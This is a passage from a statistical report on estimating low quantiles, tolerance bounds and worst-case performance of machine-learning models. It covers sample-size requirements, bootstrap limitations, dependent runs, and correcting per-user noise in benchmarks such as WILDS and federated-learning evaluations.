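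One possible reply is to treat each attack attempt as the unit of measurement and report the share of realistic attempts that succeed. This is useful for planning, but it describes the attackers in the sample, and later ones will adapt. A better reply is that worst-case results also depend on a choice, namely which changes the attacker is allowed to make. A proof that covers changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value does not cover an attacker who rotates the image, though it does hold for any change the attacker chooses within that limit.

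A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about the distribution, which is useful even without an attacker. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) explains that when the guarantee is good, users don't have to work out which inputs matter in their application. It gives the example of a programming language's default sorting routine, whose designers can't know what people will sort. A quantile computed from one company's data doesn't give another company this kind of guarantee.

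Some failures also can't be undone. A 1% quantile of 0.95 is compatible with a fatal error in almost one case in a hundred, and good results in the other cases don't make up for those deaths. In principle, u should then be much smaller, but confirming performance at a very small u takes a great many random tests, and "rare enough" may not be an acceptable standard for a harm that someone could have prevented altogether.

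Even when a single failure is unlikely, many uses can make one likely. If each use independently has a probability u of scoring below the quantile, the chance of at least one such result in N uses is

$$1-(1-u)^N$$

With u = 1% and N = 100, this is about 63%.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one result below the 1% quantile | Chance of at least one result below the 0.1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
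| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |

The 63% recurs because the chance of no failures in N independent uses, (1 − u)^N, is close to e^(−uN), which is about 0.37 when N = 1/u. If uses aren't independent, the chance of at least one failure ranges from u, when all the uses fail together, to the lower of uN and 100%, when failures overlap as little as possible. For 100 uses at u = 1%, it ranges from 1% to 100%.

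Quantiles are still useful when a system is used repeatedly, but the relevant quantile is lower. Suppose a hospital will use a system 100 times and wants a 95% chance that every score is at least t. If the uses are independent, the chance that any one score falls below t can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.05%. The hospital should therefore check the 0.05% quantile, because the 1% quantile would be falsely reassuring.

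### Which decisions each measure suits

A low quantile suits decisions where bad results happen by chance and can be tolerated or corrected. For example, a team choosing a training method can test the finished model and train again after a bad run, so it needs to know how often bad runs will happen and has little use for knowing the worst possible result.

The lowest score in a sample is more useful for finding faults than for comparing systems. A developer who looks at the lowest-scoring run may discover a corrupted file or a kind of input that nobody had considered. Anyone who publishes the minimum should also report the number of runs.

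When a law or a contract names the groups that a system must serve, the lowest group average directly measures how well the system serves the worst-served group, if each group has enough data. A company that sells land-use maps in five regions needs to know how well its model performs in Africa, however few of its images come from there. If the company suspects that the people it serves badly don't match any group on its list, the worst average over subpopulations is a better check, as long as its records include attributes that could identify them.

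Worst-case search and proof are appropriate when someone may choose inputs to cause a failure, when a single failure would be intolerable, or when a component's future uses are unknown. Search is worthwhile even when proof is impossible, because finding one failure is enough to reject a system that must never fail.

Many decisions call for more than one of these measures. The FDA's rules for glucose sensors, for example, limit the share of inaccurate readings and also ban certain errors. The bans cover only the readings in the manufacturer's study, so they constrain the lowest score in a sample. A sensor that passes could still make a forbidden error in use.

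## How many runs an estimate needs

So far we have treated model B's 20 runs as its whole distribution. In practice they are a sample of the runs that new seeds could produce, and another 20 would give different scores. A 10% quantile computed from them is therefore an estimate, which can be badly wrong when the sample is small.

### Three estimates from the same 20 scores

Let X₍ₖ₎, the k-th order statistic, be the k-th lowest score in a sample of n runs. For model B, X₍₁₎ and X₍₂₎ are 0.60 and the other 18 scores are 0.90. Three common formulas each estimate the quantile from a different position in this sorted list.

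| Formula | Position for n = 20 and u = 10% | Estimate for model B |
|---|---|---|
| The definition: the first whole number that is at least nu | 2 | 0.60 |
| Interpolation at (n + 1)u | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Interpolation at 1 + (n − 1)u | 2.9 | 0.87 |

A position of 2.9 is nine-tenths of the way from the second-lowest score to the third-lowest. Lehmann and Paromau describe the second formula as the default in NumPy and R. But NumPy's documentation lists the third formula as its default and the second as an option called "weibull". The option "inverted_cdf" follows the definition. The nine methods recommended in NumPy give values from 0.60 to 0.87 for model B, and the default gives the highest (author's calculation).

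The default also tends to overestimate low quantiles. On average, a share k/(n + 1) of all possible runs falls below the k-th lowest of n scores, so 9.5% fall below the second-lowest of 20 and 14.3% below the third-lowest. A position of 2.9 therefore corresponds to roughly the 14% quantile. With ten runs, the default is closer to the 17% quantile. The formula with (n + 1)u corrects this.

Lehmann and Paromau compared the first two formulas on real training runs and found little practical difference, with an average bias of at most about 1% of the quantile. Neighbouring scores in those data are close together, whereas model B's scores have a gap of 0.30 where the formulas disagree, so the choice of formula matters for model B.

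### The standard error of a low quantile

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a quantile it depends on how many scores lie nearby. Consider the share of sampled runs that score at or below the true quantile q. This share averages u, with a standard deviation of √(u(1 − u)/n). Near q, F rises at a rate f(q), the density of scores at that point. An error of δ in the share therefore moves the estimated score by about δ/f(q), which gives

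$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{f(q)}\sqrt{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}$$

The approximation holds for large samples from a distribution with a positive density at q. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the mean has a standard error of σ/√n. The quantile's standard error is 1.7 times as large at u = 10%, 2.1 times at 5% and 3.7 times at 1% (author's calculation). Estimating the 10% quantile as precisely as the mean would take about three times as many runs, and the 1% quantile would take about 14 times as many. A long lower tail often makes the density at q lower than the normal curve implies, which makes the quantile even harder to estimate.

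Model B is an extreme case, because its F is flat just above the 10% quantile. Suppose each new run has a 10% chance of scoring 0.60. A fresh sample of 20 contains at least two bad runs 61% of the time, which makes the second-lowest score 0.60. Otherwise, it is 0.90. More runs don't help; with 2,000, the estimate is still 0.60 about 51% of the time and 0.90 otherwise.

This happens because the failure rate equals u. If only 5% of runs failed, the true 10% quantile would be 0.90. Samples of 20 runs would still give an estimate of 0.60 about 26% of the time, but samples of 200 would do so less than 1% of the time. An estimated quantile just beside a large gap in the scores is therefore unreliable, and the share of runs on each side of the gap is more informative.

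*On Stability and Decomposition of Sample Quantiles under Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) builds a confidence interval from this standard error, replacing the density f(q) with an estimate. This is reasonable with thousands of observations, but with 20 runs only two or three scores lie near the 10% quantile, too few to estimate the density there.

### An exact interval from the sorted scores

A different method does not need the density. *Confidence interval for quantiles and percentiles* starts from the fact that each observation has a known chance, u, of falling at or below the true quantile, whatever the quantile's value. If the runs are independent and the scores continuous, the number of runs, K, that score at or below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution.

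The k-th lowest score is at or below q exactly when at least k runs are, so when K ≥ k. The l-th lowest score is above q exactly when fewer than l runs are at or below it, so when K ≤ l − 1. The interval from X₍ₖ₎ to X₍ₗ₎ therefore contains q with probability

$$P(X_{(k)} \le q \le X_{(l)}) = \sum_{s=k}^{l-1}\binom{n}{s}u^s(1-u)^{n-s}$$

An evaluator chooses k and l so that this sum reaches the desired confidence. Because k and l are whole numbers, the confidence is usually a little above the target. The method works for any continuous distribution, and ties between scores can only increase the probability that the interval contains q.

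The widest possible interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. It misses q only if every run is above q, which has probability (1 − u)ⁿ, or every run is below it, which has probability uⁿ. An interval with error rate α therefore exists only if

$$u^n + (1-u)^n \le \alpha$$

Lehmann and Paromau use this condition to list the smallest numbers of runs:

| Confidence | 25% quantile | 10% quantile | 5% quantile | 2.5% quantile | 1% quantile |
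|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 | 45 | 91 | 230 |
| 95% | 11 | 29 | 59 | 119 | 299 |
| 99% | 17 | 44 | 90 | 182 | 459 |

Model B's 20 runs are too few to give a 90% confidence interval for the 10% quantile. The widest available interval, from 0.60 to 0.90, has a guaranteed confidence of only 88%.

An interval for a low quantile is more likely to be too high than too low. With 22 runs, the true 10% quantile is below the lowest score in 9.8% of samples, which accounts for nearly all of the interval's permitted error. This error is the more dangerous one because the model is then worse than the interval suggests. Limiting its probability to at most 5% requires 29 runs.

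Medical laboratories have a stricter convention for a similar problem. They describe normal test results by the range that contains the middle 95% of healthy people, so the lower limit is a 2.5% quantile. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* gives 120 people as the recommended minimum, because this is the smallest number that allows an exact 90% interval for each limit. The table has 91 for the same confidence and quantile, but that figure allows nearly all the error on one side. Limiting the error to 5% on each side raises the minimum to 119 (author's calculation).

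### Having an interval and having a precise one

An interval computed from the minimum number of runs may be too wide to be useful. The next table gives 90% intervals for the 10% quantile. The last column shows where the ends of each interval fall, on average, in the full distribution of runs (author's calculation).

| Runs | 90% interval for the 10% quantile | Actual confidence | Average share of all runs below each end |
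|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | lowest to 8th-lowest score | 90.1% | 4% and 35% |
| 25 | lowest to 7th-lowest score | 91.9% | 4% and 27% |
| 50 | 2nd- to 9th-lowest score | 90.8% | 4% and 18% |
| 100 | 5th- to 15th-lowest score | 90.4% | 5% and 15% |

With 25 runs, the upper end of the interval for the 10% quantile is a score that, on average, more than a quarter of all runs fall below. An evaluator therefore can't use the interval to distinguish a poor result that occurs one time in ten from one that occurs one time in four.

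Whether this matters depends on how much the scores vary. For the normally distributed scores in the previous section, with a mean of 0.87, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a 10% quantile of 0.857, the interval from 25 runs extends on average from 0.850 to 0.864. It is about twice as wide as a 90% interval for the mean from the same runs, but the difference between its endpoints may be too small to affect any decision. For a model that occasionally fails outright, the interval from 25 runs might extend from 0.10 to 0.86.

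An evaluator needs about 100 runs to get a 90% interval whose ends are near the 5% and 15% quantiles, and about 600 to narrow it to near the 8% and 12% quantiles (author's calculation).

### Lehmann and Paromau's test on real training runs

Lehmann and Paromau tested how well such intervals work on real models. They ran 42 experiments on two image-classification tasks and on predicting the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Thirty-eight had about 1,000 runs each, and the other four had about 500 each. The project took around 19,000 GPU hours, or about half an hour per run.

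They treated each experiment's full set of runs as the true distribution. From each one they drew 2,000 random samples of 10, 15, 25 and 50 runs, calculated confidence intervals for seven quantiles between 5% and 95%, and checked how often the intervals contained the true value. Besides the exact method, they tested two others. One is a large-sample approximation that places the ends at positions

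$$nu \pm z\sqrt{nu(1-u)}$$

in the sorted list, where z is 1.645 for 90% confidence. The other is a version of the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the observed scores.

With 50 runs, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but with ten they did so only for quantiles near the middle, such as 25% and 75%. The binomial argument guarantees good coverage for the exact method whenever the interval exists, so the results are more useful for checking the approximations and measuring interval length. Intervals with 99% confidence were up to twice as long as the distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and Lehmann and Paromau advise against confidence levels above 90% with 25 runs or fewer.

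Their plots combine accuracy, where bad results are low, with prediction error, where they are high. They found no systematic difference between the two, but the combined plots don't show directly how well the methods do on the bad results. In a separate simulation with a long lower tail, intervals for the low quantiles were longer, as the standard error formula predicts.

Even imprecise intervals can separate two models. For example, the two sets of *Simpsons* runs with nearly equal means have intervals for the 10% quantile that don't overlap. The intervals apparently come from 25 runs each at 90% confidence. If the ends are the lowest and seventh-lowest scores, as the exact method requires, every run in the first set scored at least 0.870, while seven in the second scored 0.868 or less. If both sets came from the same distribution, the seven lowest of the 50 scores would all belong to one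 set only about 1% of the time (author's calculation). This is fairly strong evidence of a real difference, although Lehmann and Paromau picked the pair as an illustration, which makes a striking result more likely.

### Are 15 to 25 runs enough?

Lehmann and Paromau conclude that 15 to 25 runs are enough for informative intervals down to about the 10% quantile. Their table of minimum sizes supports only the upper part of that range. With 15 runs, the true 10% quantile is below every observed score in 21% of samples, so even the widest interval has only 79% confidence. An exact 90% interval requires at least 22 runs, and with 22 it extends to the eighth-lowest score.

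The advice is sound for the 25% quantile, for which nine runs are enough to form a 90% interval and 15 to 25 make it reasonably short. For the 10% quantile, 25 runs can reveal a large difference between two methods or rule out a very poor value, but they can't give a precise estimate unless the scores vary little.

Lehmann and Paromau recommend the large-sample approximation as a practical default. At 90% confidence, it needs 42 runs for the 10% quantile but only 25 for the 90% quantile. They therefore suggest reversing the sign of the scores here too, so that 25 runs are enough for the 10% quantile.

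Reversing the sign can't add information, because the scores are the same. It appears to reduce the number of runs needed only because positions in the list must lie between 1 and n. With 25 runs and u = 10%, the formula gives positions 0.03 and 4.97, and the interval isn't allowed because the first is below 1. For the 90% quantile of the reversed scores, it gives 20.03 and 24.97, which are both allowed. Converted back to the original order, these become 1.03 and 5.97, each one place higher than before.

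The moved interval is reasonable. It runs roughly from the lowest score to the sixth-lowest, which has a confidence of 89.5% by the exact formula. But the 10% quantile doesn't inherently need 42 runs, since the exact method requires 22 for either quantile, whether or not the sign is reversed. When low quantiles are harder to estimate than high ones, the cause is a long lower tail, and reversing the sign only turns it into an equally long upper tail.

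### Lower tolerance bounds

Someone who wants assurance about future runs may only need the lower end of the interval. A lower tolerance bound is a score that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of all runs exceed. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) sets out the classical method, which Wilks published in 1941. It takes the largest k for which

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j} \ge \text{confidence}$$

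and uses X₍ₖ₎ as the bound. This is the same binomial argument with only one end, so a lower tolerance bound for 90% of runs is also a lower confidence bound for the 10% quantile. At 95% confidence, the bound is the lowest score when there are 29 runs, the second-lowest when there are 46 and the third-lowest when there are 61 (author's calculation).

Nuclear engineers use the method to show that simulated accidents stay within safety limits. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to the field in the early 1990s. A common standard is 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay within the limit, which takes 59 simulations.

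Pál, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, criticises this standard because repeating the analysis can easily produce a more extreme limit. A second set of 59 simulations has an even chance of containing a result worse than any in the first. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) argues that the method is therefore not repeatable, and demonstrates the variation using random numbers in place of the simulation code.

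The guarantee is still correct, since it only requires the bound to be low enough in 95% of analyses. But the criticism shows how much the bound can vary when the sample is the minimum size. In nine out of ten samples of 29 runs, the lowest score lies between the 0.2% and 9.8% quantiles. With 61 runs, the third-lowest score lies between the 1.4% and 10% quantiles equally often (author's calculation). Both bounds have 95% confidence, but the second is less likely to be needlessly low. The study of radiological contamination describes the same trade-off between a steadier bound and a smaller sample.

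### Confidence in the mean and variation between runs

Many reinforcement learning papers plot average performance with a shaded band around it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) warn in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the band is usually a confidence interval for the mean, which is quite different from the variation between runs.

Researchers trained DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action, to drive an underpowered car up a hill. In one set of 1,000 runs, most scored near −450, while a smaller group scored near −250. The mean was about −425, which was typical of neither group. With 50 runs of DQN on this task, the 95% confidence interval for the mean was quite narrow, but the tolerance interval, which is meant to contain 90% of all runs, was much wider.

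As the number of runs grows, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards the true mean, while a tolerance interval approaches the range that contains the stated share of runs, and a lower tolerance bound approaches the quantile. In the earlier example with a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 0.004 either side with 30 runs and 0.0004 with 3,000. A lower tolerance bound for 90% of runs averages about 0.850 with 29 runs and rises towards the 10% quantile, 0.857, rather than the mean. A narrow confidence interval for the mean is therefore no evidence that individual runs rarely do badly.

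Tolerance intervals also need enough runs. Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, trained DQN 30 times per setting on the same hill task and reported intervals meant to contain at least 90% of runs with 95% confidence. If nothing is known about the distribution, 30 runs are too few to guarantee this for a two-sided interval. Even the full range from the worst run to the best has a confidence of only 82%, and reaching 95% takes 46 runs (author's calculation). This problem is easy to miss because the recipe that Patterson and colleagues give for tolerance intervals includes no check on the number of runs. Thirty runs would have been enough for a lower bound alone, which needs only 29.

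### An agent that fails in one run out of twenty

Patterson and colleagues also show how a small sample can miss failures. They trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and found that about 5% of runs scored very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In their example, all ten runs did well, so the average was too high and the variation appeared small. Four of the confidence intervals for the mean failed to include the true value, which they estimated from 250 runs.

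The sample Bernstein interval, which makes few assumptions about the distribution, did include it, but covered most of the range of possible means. In a comparison between DQN and another algorithm, it needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference that the bootstrap detected with 30.

Patterson and colleagues report that about 20 runs were enough in this case to show the high variation, and 30 to estimate the average accurately. Those numbers are too low to be sure of seeing a failure. With a 5% failure rate, 20 runs include no failure 36% of the time, and 30 runs include none 21% of the time. It takes 59 runs to bring the chance of seeing no failure below 5% (author's calculation).

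Even a perfect estimate of the 10% quantile would not reveal these failures, because they make up only 5% of runs. The interquartile mean would also miss them, because it drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Patterson and colleagues think this average is useful across collections of tasks, some of which may be trivial or impossible. But across runs of one algorithm, it can remove the failures that matter. Patterson and colleagues saw rare catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every attempt.

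### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails in the tail

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as if it were the whole distribution. It draws n scores with replacement from the n observed ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the quantile of this resample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the results serves as a 90% interval, called the percentile interval.

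The method works well for many statistics, but it can't produce a score lower than the lowest one observed. If a sample of 20 runs from model B contains no bad run, which happens 12% of the time, every new sample contains only scores of 0.90. The interval then has zero width, even though one run in ten scores 0.60. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns more generally that percentile intervals from small samples contain the true value much less often than they should.

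The bootstrap can fail near the edge of the data, even with a large sample. The lowest observed score appears in about 63% of bootstrap samples, because the chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 for large n. Those samples all have the same minimum. A new set of continuous scores would almost never repeat it, so the bootstrap misrepresents how the minimum varies. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) cites a 1981 proof by Bickel and Freedman that the ordinary bootstrap is inconsistent for such extreme quantiles, meaning that its error doesn't disappear as the sample grows.

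This result concerns quantiles that stay near the lowest score as runs are added, such as a 1% quantile from 100 runs or a 0.1% quantile from 1,000. With 1,000 runs, the 10% quantile is around the hundredth-lowest score, and the bootstrap works well if the scores near it are reasonably dense. For extreme quantiles, *Extremal Quantile Regression* describes two replacements for the ordinary bootstrap. Subsampling draws samples smaller than the original and is valid under general conditions. The "extremal bootstrap" simulates scores from a distribution with the same kind of tail and is more accurate if its stronger assumptions hold.

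The version that Lehmann and Paromau tested extends the data below the lowest score. It draws a random level v between 0 and 1 and converts it into a score by interpolation. When v is below 1/(n + 1), it uses

$$X_{(1)} + (X_{(2)} - X_{(1)})\log\big((n+1)v\big)$$

The logarithm is negative there, so the result is lower than X₍₁₎ by an amount that depends on the gap between the two lowest scores. If those scores are equal, the method can't produce a lower one. When all 20 runs score 0.90, it therefore has the same problem as the ordinary bootstrap. If one run scores 0.60 and the other 19 score 0.90, the gap is 0.30, and about 12% of the simulated samples contain an accuracy below zero, which is impossible (author's calculation).

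In Lehmann and Paromau's tests, the bootstrap's coverage fell to around 85% in some cases where the sample was too small for the other methods. They see it as an option when nothing else is available. But a sample too small for an exact interval contains little information about the tail, so the bootstrap relies on an assumption about the tail's shape.

### Runs that are not independent

All these sample sizes assume independent runs. When runs share a cause of failure, the later ones add less information than the first. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) makes the same point about people who compare the outputs of two models, stating that any dependence between their judgments can only reduce the effective sample size. This is true when dependent results resemble one another, as they usually do, but results that tend to offset one another can make an estimate more precise.

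Suppose an evaluator splits the data into training and test sets in six different ways and trains five models on each split. The 30 runs form six groups of m = 5. Let ρ be the correlation, within a group, between one run scoring at or below the quantile and another doing so. A standard formula for grouped samples gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the share below the quantile equally well:

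$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.5, the 30 runs are only as informative as ten independent runs. If ρ is 1, meaning the split alone determines whether a run is bad, they are as informative as six. Six independent runs have a 53% chance of including none from the worst tenth of the distribution, compared with 4% for 30. The binomial formula would still return an interval from the 30 scores, with no sign that its stated confidence was wrong.

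Drawing a new split as well as a new seed for every run solves this problem. The 30 scores are then independent given the available data, and training takes about the same amount of compute. Scores recorded at different points within one training run are even more clearly dependent, so 30 of them do not count as 30 runs.

Sharing seeds between two methods, by contrast, doesn't affect the interval for either one. Paul and Nema gave run i of every setting the same initial weights and starting positions so that differences between settings would depend less on chance, but the 30 runs of each setting still differed from one another. But an evaluator who compares two settings should treat their runs as pairs, because calculations that assume two independent samples, like the one for the *Simpsons* runs, no longer apply.

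## How noise in each score distorts the tail

Even a very large sample of users can give a misleading low quantile if each user's score comes from only a few items. Suppose a model classifies 90% of every user's messages correctly in the long run, and an evaluator tests ten messages from each user. About 7% of users will score 0.7 or less by chance, and the 10% quantile will be 0.8, even though the model is equally accurate for every user.

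### Real differences and noise

Let p be a user's true accuracy, meaning the share of right answers the model would give on an unlimited supply of that user's items. The evaluator tests m items and observes the score X, the share of them that the model gets right. If the items are independent, X varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/m. Across all users,

$$\text{variance of } X = \text{variance of } p + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{m}$$

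The first term comes from real differences between users and the second from noise. Milletarì and Kundu's formula for an agent's average success rate has the same two terms but divides both by the number of tasks. We want the spread of the scores themselves, so we don't divide, and adding users reduces neither term. As the number of users grows, the observed distribution converges to the distribution of noisy scores. Only more items per user will bring it closer to the distribution of true accuracies.

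Repeated items provide less information than the same number of distinct items. *WILDS* removed reviews in which a person had reused the same text, to keep the effective number of reviews per person high.

The same problem affects agents, with tasks as the units and attempts as the items. On Thinkingbox, for example, Qwen3.8-27B had an observed 10% quantile of 0 because it failed all 20 attempts on more than a tenth of the tasks. But a model with a true success probability of 5% on a task would still fail all 20 attempts 36% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B may therefore be able to solve some of those tasks, and testing it on more tasks would not show which ones.

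Noise usually makes a measured low quantile too low, because far more users have true accuracies above that point than below it, and some of them score below it by chance. But noise can also make the quantile too high and partly hide a small group that gets poor results. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.5 for 12% of users and 0.9 for the rest. The true 10% quantile is 0.5, but with ten items per user the measured quantile is 0.6, because more than a third of the users whose true accuracy is 0.5 score 0.6 or better by chance.

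In a large population, noise never raises the observed tail mean. The observed scores of the truly worst tenth of users average out to the true tail mean, and the tenth with the lowest observed scores must have an average at least as low.

### Correcting the Amazon result

On Amazon-WILDS, which tests models on 75 reviews from each reviewer, average accuracy was 71.9% and the 10th percentile across reviewers was 53.8%. A normal approximation, calculated for this report, gives a rough estimate of how much of that gap is noise.

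If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9%, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.719 × 0.281/75), or 5.2 percentage points. The 10% quantile would be 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, at about 65%, which agrees with the 65.4% that *WILDS* calculates for this case.

The observed 53.8% implies a much larger standard deviation, (0.719 − 0.538)/1.28, or about 0.141. The correction then takes three steps:

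1. The observed variance is 0.141², or about 0.0199.
2. The average of p(1 − p) equals 0.719 × 0.281 minus the variance of p. Solving the equation above for the variance of p gives about 0.0175, which leaves 0.0025 for noise.
3. The true accuracies therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.132, and their 10% quantile is 0.719 − 1.28 × 0.132, or about 55%.

Noise lowers the published figure by only about one percentage point, although it would put the 10% quantile nearly seven points below the mean if all reviewers were alike. The variance of the noise adds to the variance of the real differences, but their standard deviations don't add, so the same noise has little effect when the real differences are large and much more when the units are nearly the same.

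The normal curve isn't quite right for these scores because it puts about 2% of reviewers above 100%. A beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can have a long lower tail, also gives a corrected value of about 55%.

With only ten reviews per person, the same model and reviewers would have an observed 10% quantile of about 48%. (Scores from ten reviews are multiples of 10%, so the published figure would be 40% or 50%.) Two benchmarks can therefore report quite different low quantiles for the same model because one tests more items per user.

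### One error in twelve

Small test sets also affect the percentiles in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* On EMNIST-10, a dataset of handwritten digits, the 5th percentile of accuracy was 100% for clients that took part in training and 91.7% for those that did not. It looks as if the model is noticeably less accurate for a group of new clients.

But 91.7% is also the score for 11 right answers out of 12. TensorFlow's *load data*, the documentation page for a standard version of this dataset, lists 40,832 test examples from 3,383 writers, or about 12 per writer. If the clients in the experiment had test sets of that size, one mistake would lower a client's score from 100% to 91.7%.

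The average accuracies were 99.6% for participating clients and 98.9% for the others. Suppose that clients within each group are identical and have 12 test examples each. The chance of at least one mistake is then

$$1 - 0.996^{12} \approx 4.7\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.989^{12} \approx 12.4\%$$

Only the second is above 5%, so the 5th percentiles would be 100% and 91.7%, as published (author's calculation). The percentiles are therefore no evidence that some new clients do worse than others. They are also sensitive to small changes in the average. If the participating clients' average had been 99.5%, 5.8% of them would have had at least one mistake, and both groups would have had a 5th percentile of 91.7%.

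The paper gives clients in both groups a similar number of examples so that a difference in test-set size doesn't create a difference in the percentiles, but this doesn't reduce the noise. The gap between the groups appears to be real, since an error rate of 1.1% is almost three times 0.4%, and the averages show it more clearly than the percentiles do.

### Equal numbers of items

When users have different numbers of items, those with few items tend to have the lowest scores. Suppose every user has a true accuracy of 0.9, but half have ten items and half have 100. The 10% quantile is 0.80, and about 99% of the users at or below it have ten items. The model is equally accurate for both groups, but this result could be misread as evidence that it performs worse for users with few items.

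Noise may explain part of the result in *LEAF*, where including Twitter users with as few as three tweets sharply lowered the 25th percentile. Accuracy on a few tweets is a very rough measurement.

Testing every user on the same number of items removes this effect, but it requires leaving out users with too few items and ignoring everyone else's extra items. *WILDS* did both, so its low quantile is more reliable but doesn't describe occasional reviewers. Even with equal numbers of items, the noise varies between users because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. With 75 items, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.058 for a user with p = 0.5 and 0.035 for one with p = 0.9.

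An alternative is to keep everyone and correct for the noise statistically.

### Fitted distributions and shrunken scores

A hierarchical model assumes that true accuracies vary between users according to a distribution such as the normal or the beta, and that each user's score varies around that user's true accuracy. The evaluator uses all the scores to estimate the parameters of the distribution of true accuracies, then calculates the low quantile from that distribution. The Amazon correction above is a simple version of this method. The evaluator can keep users with few items, because the model allows for the extra noise in their scores.

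The weakness is that the assumed distribution determines the shape of the tail. In the earlier example, 12% of users have a true accuracy of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9. The mean is 0.852 and the standard deviation is 0.13. A normal distribution with these values has a 10% quantile of 0.69, but the true 10% quantile is 0.5. No amount of data will correct this error if the evaluator keeps fitting a normal distribution.

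A hierarchical model can also improve the estimate for each user, by moving the observed score towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the normal case, the shrunken score is

$$\hat p = \mu + B\,(X - \mu), \qquad B = \frac{\text{variance of } p}{\text{variance of } X}$$

where μ is the average accuracy. For Amazon with ten reviews per person, B is about 0.49, so the estimate for a reviewer with four correct predictions out of ten is 56%, not 40%. That is sensible, since someone with such a low score has probably had some bad luck.

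*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) gives an extreme example with coins. Suppose someone flips many coins twice each, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up for about a quarter of them. Biased coins would produce more matching pairs, so nearly all the coins must be close to fair. A coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too, although its own record suggests that it always lands heads.

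Sorting the shrunken scores and reading off the 10% quantile gives a value that is too high. Each shrunken score is a better estimate for its user than the raw score, but as a group they vary too little, with only B times the variance of the true accuracies. The table shows the size of the error for a population like the Amazon reviewers, whose true 10% quantile is about 55% (author's calculation, using the normal approximation).

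| Reviews per person | 10% quantile of raw scores | 10% quantile of shrunken scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 60% |
| 25 | 52% | 58% |
| 75 | 54% | 56% |
| 300 | 55% | 55% |

With ten reviews, the raw scores put the low quantile seven points too low, and the shrunken scores put it five points too high. The second error is more dangerous because it makes the model look better than it is. Using √B instead of B would give the scores the right spread but make the estimates for individual users less accurate. It's simpler to estimate the quantile from the fitted distribution and keep the shrunken scores for questions about individual users.

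### Recovering true accuracies from few items

One can also estimate the distribution of true accuracies without assuming its shape. Tian and colleagues consider a large number of units, each with its own unknown success probability and a few independent trials. One of their examples records whether each of a million people had flu in each of five years. Five years is too short to estimate one person's risk, but the million records together contain a lot of information about how risk varies between people.

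Their method starts from the fact that k items all come out right with probability pᵏ, the quantity called pass^k for agents. If a user has x right answers out of m, the share of all possible sets of k items that contain only right answers is

$$\binom{x}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The average of this share over all users is an unbiased estimate of the average of pᵏ. The evaluator calculates this estimate for every k from 1 to m, then searches by computer for a distribution of accuracies, on a fine grid between 0 and 1, whose averages of pᵏ match the estimates as closely as possible.

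Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, instead choose the distribution that makes the observed counts of right answers most probable. This method needs no tuning and works for larger m, where Tian and colleagues' method fails because its estimates of the high powers become too noisy.

Both papers measure error by the earth mover's distance. In terms of quantiles, this is the average gap between the estimated and true quantile functions:

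$$W = \int_0^1 \left|\hat q(v) - q(v)\right| dv$$

The next table shows how W scales with the number of items, m, and the number of users, N, omitting constant factors.

| Method | Order of the error W | Range of m |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 1/√m + 1/√N | any |
| Tian and colleagues | 1/m | up to about log N |
| Vinayak and colleagues | 1/m | up to about log N |
| Vinayak and colleagues | 1/√(m log N) | from about log N to just under N^(2/9) |

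For raw scores, the error stays at about 1/√m no matter how many users there are. The other two methods use the additional users to remove some of the noise, but their guarantees are weaker than they may appear.

The full bound from Tian and colleagues is π/m plus a sampling term that grows with 3^m/√N. With ten items, π/m alone is 0.31, and 3¹⁰/√N doesn't fall to 1 until there are about 3.5 billion users. The bound is for the least favourable population, and Tian and colleagues report that the method performs well on real datasets. They also prove that every method has an expected error above 1/(4m) on some populations, no matter how many users there are. With ten items, that is 2.5 percentage points.

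Vinayak and colleagues' proof doesn't clearly cover a dataset the size of Amazon-WILDS either. It allows up to about N^(2/9) reviews per person, where N is the number of reviewers. With 1,334 reviewers, that is about 5, far below the dataset's 75. They conjecture that the result holds up to about N^(2/3), which would be 121.

W averages the error over all quantiles, so most of the error could be in the low tail. The error in the tail mean M(u) can be as large as W/u (author's derivation), so a distribution with an overall error of 0.025 could have a 10% tail mean that is wrong by 0.25. The error at a single quantile has no such limit, because the quantile function can jump.
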